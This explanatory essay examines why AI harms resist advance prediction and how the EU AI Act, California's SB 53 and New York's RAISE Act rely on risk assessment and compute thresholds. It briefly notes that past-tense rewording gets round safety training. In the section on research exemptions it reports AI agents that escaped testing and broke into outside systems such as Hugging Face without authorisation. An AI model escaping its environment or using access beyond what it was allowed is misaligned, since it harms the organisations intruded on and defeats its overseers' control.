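# Why the harms of AI systems are hard to predict, and what that means for regulation: opacity, emergent behaviour and adaptive learning

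## Predicting harm before release, and three properties that get in the way

Ex ante risk assessment means identifying the possible harms of a product or technology, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is, before anyone releases or uses it. Regulators have long asked for such assessments of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and many now ask for assessments of artificial intelligence (AI). Predictive risk governance is regulation whose duties and permissions depend on the results. For example, regulators might require a developer who finds a high risk to reduce it, or prohibit the developer from selling the product.

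The method suits modern AI poorly. Most AI systems now in use are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to apply risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace to such systems in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They name three obstacles: AI systems adapt to new contexts, they are hard to inspect, and they can show emergent behaviour that changes in kind over time.

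### The risk process

Standards bodies differ over the details of risk management, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a common core. The first stage is planning, which sets the scope of the assessment and the limit on acceptable risk. Assessors then identify sources of harm, the events that could follow and their consequences. They analyse each item by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluate it by comparing that estimate with the limit. Where the risk is too high, they mitigate it with a design change or a restriction on use, then repeat the process.

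Safety standards define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. For example, a hypothetical firm sells 200,000 electric kettles a year. Its complaint records suggest that a handle cracks and scalds someone once in every 50,000 kettles, or four times for a year's sales. Each scald costs £3,000 in treatment and lost earnings, so the expected harm is £12,000. A wiring fault starts a fire in perhaps one kettle in five million, or 0.04 fires for a year's sales. A fire costs £500,000 on average, so the expected harm is £20,000. If both repairs cost the same, the firm should fix the wiring first. But this ranking depends on the estimate of a very rare event. If the true rate of fires is one in fifty million, the expected harm from fires falls to £2,000 and the firm should fix the handle first.

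Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk by dividing the machine into parts, measuring how often each part fails and combining the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the same procedure for a power grid, with its generators, lines, transformers and breakers, and point out that modern AI models cannot be divided into components in this way.

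Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds instead. Extra safeguards apply once a model reaches a given level on, for instance, tests of hacking skill. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances, such as who might attempt it, and so don't show how likely it is. Accident records could help to estimate this likelihood, but databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports and may overrepresent the cases that drew the most attention.

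### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The kettle firm could estimate the chance of harm by counting complaints. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases like this, where someone can measure the chance of each outcome, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can. He drew the distinction to explain business profit. A merchant who knows that one shipment in a hundred sinks can insure against the loss and treat it as a fixed cost. A chance that nobody can measure is harder to turn into a cost, and Knight traced profit to such chances.

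Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, distinguishes a further condition, ignorance, in which the assessor does not have a full list of possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 could not have put a probability on damage to the ozone layer, because nobody connected the two until the 1970s. Uncertainty leaves the assessor without a sound likelihood to use in the analysis step of the risk process. Ignorance causes a failure earlier, at identification, and the later steps may then go smoothly even though the list of outcomes is incomplete.

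The philosopher Dominic Roser, whose argument the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises, doubts that Knight's distinction matters in practice. He holds that policymakers almost always have some probability available, if only a rough personal estimate, and should use it when they have nothing better. Wisakanto and colleagues take a similar approach. Where no failure records exist, they ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down their assumptions. This is a reasonable way to reach a decision but a weaker basis for a legal duty, because a regulator has little to check such judgements against. Roser's argument also does not help much with ignorance, since assessors cannot attach a probability to an outcome they have not identified. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin for the unforeseen,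 and it is hard to see what else an assessor could do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting would reveal some of these harms, but it would also make them harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling revisit his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not foresee smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time later generations could see the damage, cities had been built around cars.

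The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support among the elements of control in this sense. A new technology may therefore be easy to change and still go uncontrolled because no agency has the staff or the mandate to act.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so early rules may prove useless or harmful, and late ones may leave society exposed. Some systems escape the dilemma because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download,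 and where many businesses depend on a single model, a late repair disrupts their work.

Collingridge recommended measures beyond better forecasting: keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance is insensitive to error, and preferring "corrigible" decisions, meaning those that people can still correct once they learn more. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

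### From written rules to learned weights

The difficulty specific to AI starts with how developers build it. Suppose a bank wants software to decide loan applications. A programmer could write rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is at least four times the repayments, they have missed no payment in two years, and their other debts are less than 40% of their income, and that refuse it otherwise. Anyone who reads those rules can tell what the program will do with an applicant it has never processed. For example, it will refuse anyone who missed a payment last spring, whatever their income.

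The bank could instead train a neural network on, say, 100,000 past loans. The network receives each application as a row of 20 numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. The last unit produces a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends if the score is above 0.5. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with what the borrowers did and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. With two layers of 50 units between the application and the score, the finished network contains 3,651 adjustable numbers, and no single one of them corresponds to a rule about missed payments.

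A model of this kind is sub-symbolic, meaning that its knowledge lies in many numerical weights and not in rules that a person can read. To find out whether someone with a missed payment can get a loan, the bank has to feed in trial applicants or run software that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. The loan network is tiny compared with general-purpose models, which can write text or computer code on almost any subject and contain billions or trillions of weights, as Bengio and colleagues note.

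### Opacity, emergence and adaptation

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying or explaining its result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave this idea a formal definition. When the loan network refuses an applicant, a loan officer can print out every multiplication behind the score and still be unable to explain the refusal. Opacity is relative to a person, so even the rule-based program is opaque to a customer who is not allowed to see its code. The bank could fix that by publishing the code, but publishing the network's weights would do very little to make the network less opaque. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, are working on the problem, but Bengio and colleagues report that their techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

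An emergent capability is an ability that larger or later models have and smaller or earlier ones lack. Small language models get most three-digit additions wrong. Much larger ones get most of them right, although developers train them in the same way, to predict text, and did not set out to teach them arithmetic. An ability can be emergent in this sense even if someone could have predicted it. Researchers dispute whether some of the apparent jumps in ability are real or result from how the tests are scored. Wisakanto and colleagues use "emergent" more broadly, to include behaviour that arises when an AI system interacts with its surroundings or other AI systems.

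In adaptive learning, also called continual learning, new data changes a system's weights or stored memory after the system has been assessed. For example, an email filter may adjust its weights whenever a user marks a message as spam, so the filter running in June differs from the one tested in January. A locked model's weights stay fixed until the developer issues a new version, but it can still go wrong through drift, which is a change in the data it receives or the setting it is used in. A loan-approval model trained on data from years of low interest rates will keep approving the same kinds of borrower after rates double, even though more of them default. Some products fall in between, such as a chatbot with locked weights and a stored memory of past conversations that grows with use.

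### Four grounds for a prediction

An engineer can base a prediction that a new kettle will be safe on four things. The first is its mechanism: steam bends a metal strip, which cuts the power. The second is testing, in which a laboratory has boiled a few hundred kettles thousands of times each. The third is precedent, which here means last year's model and its complaint record. The fourth is constancy, since the kettle in a customer's kitchen next year will be the same as the ones the laboratory tested, apart from wear. Predictions about AI systems rely on the same grounds.

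Opacity prevents people from predicting an AI system's harms from an understanding of how it works. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, whose systems often have to meet numerical standards of reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This is a serious loss, but it is possible to predict something's effects without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could still predict its main effects because they had long experience of it and because neither the drug nor the human body changed in the meantime.

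Precedent and constancy are also weaker supports for predicting the harms of AI. Experience with a small model is still a guide to a larger one, but a poor guide to emergent abilities, which the small model lacked. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict which behaviours will appear when they train a new model. Adaptive learning removes constancy because the system changes after it is assessed. Drift causes a similar problem when the conditions around a system change, even if the system stays the same.

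The remaining ground for prediction is testing, which companies and governments rely on when making decisions about release. But a test covers only a sample of situations, and applying its results to other situations requires support from the other grounds. Engineers know that a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30 because they understand how load acts on steel. They have no comparable understanding of how a model refuses a dangerous request. Researchers have found that merely putting such a request in the past tense can get round the safety training. Emergence adds another difficulty because testers are unlikely to write a test for an ability that nobody expects. When a system changes through adaptive learning, its old test scores apply to an earlier version.

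Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores still stayed close to those of more reliable models.

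Few systems have all three properties in full. The loan network is opaque, but it does only one job. If the bank locks its weights and the economy holds steady, tests on recent applicants should predict next month's decisions fairly well. A large language model with locked weights also has some constancy, but its wide range of uses leaves far more room for emergent behaviour. Harm is hardest to predict in a general-purpose model that goes on learning from its users. Its assessor can't reason from how the model works, can rely only partly on precedent, and has to repeat the tests because the model keeps changing.

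## Legal texts: what regulators assume can be known in advance

Despite these difficulties, legislators have written duties to assess risks in advance into AI law. Such a duty makes sense only if somebody can carry it out, so the wording of these laws is evidence of what their drafters thought people could know about a system before using it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers many kinds of AI products, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act (2025) cover only developers of the most powerful models.

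### The rules and their dates

The AI Act has two main sets of risk duties. One applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must run a risk management process much like the one in the previous section. The other applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

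The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems such as recruitment software, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, so Article 9 does not bind anyone yet.

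The Omnibus also added prohibitions concerning sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in its note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Providers don't have to predict harm to comply with bans like these, because the legislature has already decided that the practice is harmful.

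SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. An analysis for the California Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The state sets no level of safety that a company's framework must reach.

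The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares this approach with the laws of California and Illinois. The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. As a result, neither American law makes permission to release a model depend on a correct prediction.

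### What an assessor has to know

Article 9 requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. This assumes that people can write a useful list of harms in advance. The list need not be complete, because "foreseeable" leaves out harms that no reasonable provider would have thought of. SB 53 relies more heavily on a list, since it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the things the law specifies. It must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A model that told thousands of people to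 take the wrong dose of a medicine would be hard to fit into any of these categories.

The European high-risk rules also assume that a system's purpose limits its use. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers have to assess that use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This approach works well for the loan network in the previous section, because a bank has little reason to use it for anything but loans, but badly for a large language model, because customers may use it for almost anything.

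According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, draft EU guidance addresses this problem by advising providers of multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or else accept the high-risk duties. A customer who still uses such a system to screen job applicants after the provider has excluded high-risk uses can become the legal provider under Article 25. Responsibility would then pass to a firm that probably knows much less about the model than its developer does. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, the draft guidance relies less on the stated purpose, and realistic ways for the system to fail can also make it high-risk.

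Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The results are useful only if the tests resemble later use. Providers who follow official European standards will be legally presumed to comply, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), so the committees that write the standards will largely decide which tests count. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly to give these committees more time. The Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards were available, but Cuatrecasas notes that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this condition and chose fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before there is an agreed way to test for compliance.

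An assessment also loses its value if the product changes too much, so the Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Similarly, under the transitional rules, a high-risk system that is on the market before the cut-off date is generally exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes its design. A hiring system sold in 2027 could stay exempt for years even as jobs and applicants change, because those changes don't alter its design.

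Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Investigators can often use logs and the order of events to show that a system probably caused an accident, even if they can't explain what happened inside the network. Harms spread across many people are harder to trace. If a hiring model wrongly rejects three more of every hundred women than of every hundred men, no single applicant can tell whether she was rejected because of the bias, and there may be no obvious incident to report.

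### Training compute as a sign of capability

A general-purpose model has no single use from which regulators could infer its dangers, so legislators chose another indicator, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and also counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task.

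Compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. A common approximation of the compute used to train a standard language model is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model (2024), which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

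Neither number came from a measurement of where serious harm begins. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore covered GPT-4 and very few other models. Two months earlier, President Biden had used 10²⁶ in an executive order to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. That figure was above the estimate for any model then known, and California kept it after President Trump revoked the order. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently did not think that one number could indicate danger in every field.

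A threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ as about a hundred times below the compute of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If estimates can differ this much, outsiders will struggle to tell which models a compute threshold covers unless developers disclose the figures.

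A forum user reports a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), which would make it close to the count in SB 53. A highly capable model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, so its developer need not publish the transparency report that the law requires for each new frontier model. The developer may still have to maintain a framework if it has trained a larger model. This could apply to Anthropic, because "most" leaves room for some models above the threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the company's strongest models are among them.

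Better training methods explain much of the change. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. Performance that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore exempts more capable models every year.

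Gains from reinforcement learning are another reason to distrust any single measure of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps in scores mean little. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

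Drafters had some warning of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that more efficient training could put capable and risky models below the 10²⁶ threshold, which already missed models from companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. US government tests had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than similar American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. The amount of compute used would not have revealed that weakness, since a capable model may or may not be easy to hijack.

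Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Sara Hooker (2024) is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to rely on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, favoured combining compute with other measures. SB 53 adds a revenue test, but that test only narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties and does not bring in dangerous models below the compute threshold.

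The European rule fits the idea of a filter fairly well. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new Act. California's SB 53 makes the 10²⁶ threshold part of its definition of the models it covers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a state department must report each year from 2027 on whether to update the definition, but the report does not itself bring any model within the law. SB 53 thus depends much more than the AI Act on compute being a good measure of capability.

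### Whether danger begins at release

Product safety law usually takes effect when a product reaches the market, and the AI Act largely follows that model. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before providers place them on the market or put them into service. This lets a university or company experiment without first preparing the documents for a commercial product, which is sensible if the experiments stay in the laboratory.

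In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission's AI Office nevertheless sent the companies formal requests for information, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments that they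 cannot break out of.

The argument for exemption is that the agents were taking part in tests, the Act excludes testing before release, and an accident during a test does not make the test a sale. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 supports this argument, since it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

One reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and these words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A defender of the exemption can answer that the duty begins only at release, even though it then covers risks from development. Another reply is that Article 2 denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face is part of the real world. But the Act defines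 such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and this definition fits poorly with an escape that the developer did not plan.

The Commission's best argument is about timing. The exclusion covers activity before release, so it is much harder to apply to further tests of a model that is already on sale. For a model that had never been released, the text favours the companies. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it could open formal proceedings that month, although the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

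California's drafters recognised that a model can be dangerous before its release. The California Legislature's text of SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident. Most of the incidents that SB 53 lists involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The law applied at the right stage, but its list of harms was too narrow to cover a large intrusion that injured nobody.

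California may now widen its law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for independent safety testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and for state power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training would close the gap in timing. Shutdown powers would help with dangers that the tests miss, but only if someone notices them in time and the model is still on computers its developer controls.

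### Objections to regulating AI through risk

Several scholars think the problem goes deeper than the wording of particular articles. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2023) argues that treating AI harms as risks is a choice with consequences. Risk regulation works best where people can measure the harm, and works poorly for injuries to dignity or equality that are hard to quantify. It can also make political choices look technical. For example, when a provider decides that a hiring system's remaining error rate is acceptable, it is also deciding how many people may unfairly lose the chance of a job. Because the goal of risk regulation is to fix a technology so that people can use it, regulators are less likely to ask whether anyone should use it at all.

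Kaminski's comparison with tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, matters most for prediction. A lawsuit starts from harm that has already happened, and the evidence that comes out in court can teach companies and regulators something nobody predicted. Risk regulation of AI often lacks this feedback. Tort also has obvious weaknesses, since compensation comes too late for people who have died and a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. These are reasons to use lawsuits alongside risk assessment, but they do little to justify relying on an assessment that missed the harm.

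Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that AI regulation has concentrated on immediate harms, such as biased lending, and neglected large, unlikely ones, such as damage to political institutions. Developers have little incentive to prevent these larger harms because most of the damage would fall on others. Kolt calls for "algorithmic preparedness", by analogy with planning for pandemics. Part of this criticism is out of date, because Kolt was responding to early drafts of the AI Act. Legislators have since added duties for systemic risks, and SB 53 deals almost entirely with catastrophes. But preparedness also includes measures that don't depend on predicting the specific harm, just as a hospital can keep spare ventilators without knowing which virus will arrive.

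In *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (2025), Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen explain why some disasters would be hard to foresee even with excellent tests. They compare AI to other complex systems, such as epidemics and the climate, in which small causes can have disproportionate effects and failures can cascade from one part to another. Their examples include models that learn from text written by other models, and AI systems connected to critical infrastructure. In cases like these, an assessor who examines one product at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. For example, if twenty banks each test a trading model against last year's market, every model may pass, and all twenty may still sell the same shares on the same afternoon. The comparison shows a real weakness in product-by-product assessment, but not how often AI will cause such cascades.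 Some complex systems are also predictable in useful ways. Epidemiologists, for instance, can often forecast next week's flu cases quite well.

Another objection is that the AI Act's legal category of "systemic risk" consists mostly of what Knight called uncertainty, and that naming it a risk does not make it more measurable. In banking, systemic risk means that one institution's failure can bring down others, and supervisors can study it through records of who owes money to whom. The AI Act applies the term to risks from high-impact capabilities that have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely, and it presumes that a model has these capabilities based on the compute used to train it. A model can therefore enter the category before anyone has identified how it could cause harm or estimated the probability.

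This criticism of the word is fair, but it also helps the law's defenders. If regulators had to prove a specific danger before imposing any duties, they would have to wait for evidence that, as Collingridge warned, arrives too late. A category based on capability lets them act earlier. The law then requires the provider of a model in that category to "assess and mitigate" its risks. This is a problem because classifying the model does not make its risks measurable.

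### How far the laws provide for uncertainty

Defenders can also point out that the drafters expected to be wrong about some things. Article 9 defines risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life, and requires providers to consider risks that post-market monitoring reveals. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model. The EU's code of practice for such models lists four systemic risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and calls for signatories to look for others. Incident reports serve a similar purpose in California and New York.

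These provisions largely rebut the criticism that legislators assume every harm can be listed or that a product never changes. They help less when the first mistake is irreversible or hard to notice. A provider can revise its assessment only after someone recognises a harm, and as the hiring example showed, some harms produce no incident. Monitoring after sale also cannot catch an escape that happens before release.

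The European high-risk rules also require a judgement that providers cannot postpone by monitoring the system further. Article 9 requires them to reduce risks until they judge the remainder acceptable, and to finish testing before the system goes on sale. It has no separate procedure for a provider that can't tell how large the remaining risk is. Such a provider has to treat the risk as acceptable or keep the system off the market, and its commercial interest favours the first choice. The Act's strongest assumption is that a competent provider will know enough to decide by the date of sale.

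The duties for general-purpose models depend less on successful prediction. Providers must evaluate these models with methods that reflect "the state of the art", which they can do even when the best available tests are poor. The American laws depend on prediction even less. Under SB 53, a developer could in principle admit in its published framework that it has no reliable way to estimate a particular risk, follow the framework, and release the model.

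## Philosophical arguments: can a system be trusted without being understood?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to decide before selling it whether its remaining risks are acceptable, even if nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. Scientists have faced a similar problem since the 1940s, when they began using electronic computers for calculations no one could check by hand. Philosophers of science disagree about when people may believe such results, and much of what they say about computer simulations also applies to neural networks.

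### Opaque to whom, and when

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if, at t, X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and sometimes on the person. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to write down.

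Opacity in this sense can be temporary. A new employee may find the bank's rule-based loan program opaque on Monday and understand it by Friday. Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. "Impossible" here takes account of human limits, such as finite memory and a finite lifetime, so a process can be essentially opaque to humans even if someone with unlimited time could check every step.

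The loan network from the first section performs 3,550 multiplications to score one application. A clerk who did one every ten seconds would finish in about ten hours. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion weights to produce a single token, which would take the same clerk about 128,000 years. The large model is essentially opaque to any human, and the small one apparently is not.

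*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates Humphreys' definition in terms of being able to access and survey the steps. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) argues that both definitions are too narrow. The clerk's case suggests one reason to agree, since the clerk would still be unable to explain a refusal after surveying every step of the small network's calculation.

### What disclosure can cure

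A law that makes companies disclose more will reduce some kinds of opacity but not others. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on what makes it opaque. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the scale at which learned models work and the way people reason. For example, people explain a refused loan with two or three reasons, whereas a neural network that assesses loans spreads its decision over thousands of weights.

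Disclosure removes secrecy. It also partly addresses lack of skill, because a refused applicant who can't read code can ask a consumer group to read it for them. It doesn't help with the mismatch of scale, which affects even the developers, who have every file.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, asks what a skilled person with full access could know about a system, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. They might know the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. They might also know how the code carries out that algorithm, or what happened in a particular run, when one machine processed one set of data. Each kind of knowledge is possible without the others.

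Knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion is easy to overlook. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data and make correct code produce wrong results. Creel also discusses software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, often using their number of past arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias. An auditor could not find it by reading the code and would have to know how the police records came about.

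Regulators can learn a lot about a system's code and particular runs by requiring companies to hand over code, data records and logs. Disclosure helps less with understanding the algorithm. A developer can publish the procedure that trained a network, which is often well known already, but has no readable version of what the network learned. Experiments are needed to determine how far interpretability tools can recover one.

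### From opacity to unpredictability

It is tempting to conclude that if nobody understands a system, nobody can predict the harm it will do. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody knows all the steps that matter for justifying or explaining what a large neural network does.
2. Without this knowledge, nobody can work out what the network will do with inputs that it has not yet received.
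3. Working out a system's behaviour from its mechanism is the only sound basis for predicting that behaviour.
4. Nobody can predict a system's harms without predicting its behaviour.

It would follow that nobody has a sound basis for predicting the harms of a large neural network.

The claim in premise 1 that people lack this knowledge is true of today's large networks, for the reasons Humphreys and Burrell give. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because anyone with a copy of a network can find out what it will do with a new input by running it. If the weights are fixed and the program makes no random choices, the copy will give exactly the same answer as the original. Humphreys remarks that a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless. A copy of the loan network meets this requirement because it runs in a fraction of a second.

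But this works for only one input at a time. If each of the 20 numbers on a loan application could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible applications, far more than the bank could ever run. A written rule about missed payments determines the outcome for an enormous number of them at once. Risk assessors need general predictions like this because they don't know which applications will come in, so premise 2 is true for the predictions that matter most.

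Premise 4, that predicting harm requires predicting behaviour, is too strong. If the bank lends at most £20,000 to anyone and lets the network approve at most 1,000 loans a year, the network's bad decisions can't lose the bank more than £20 million in principal a year, whatever is in the weights. Engineers can often limit harm in this way without understanding the system inside the limits. The method works less well for an AI agent that can write code and send messages, since nobody knows how to put a comparable figure on the damage it could do.

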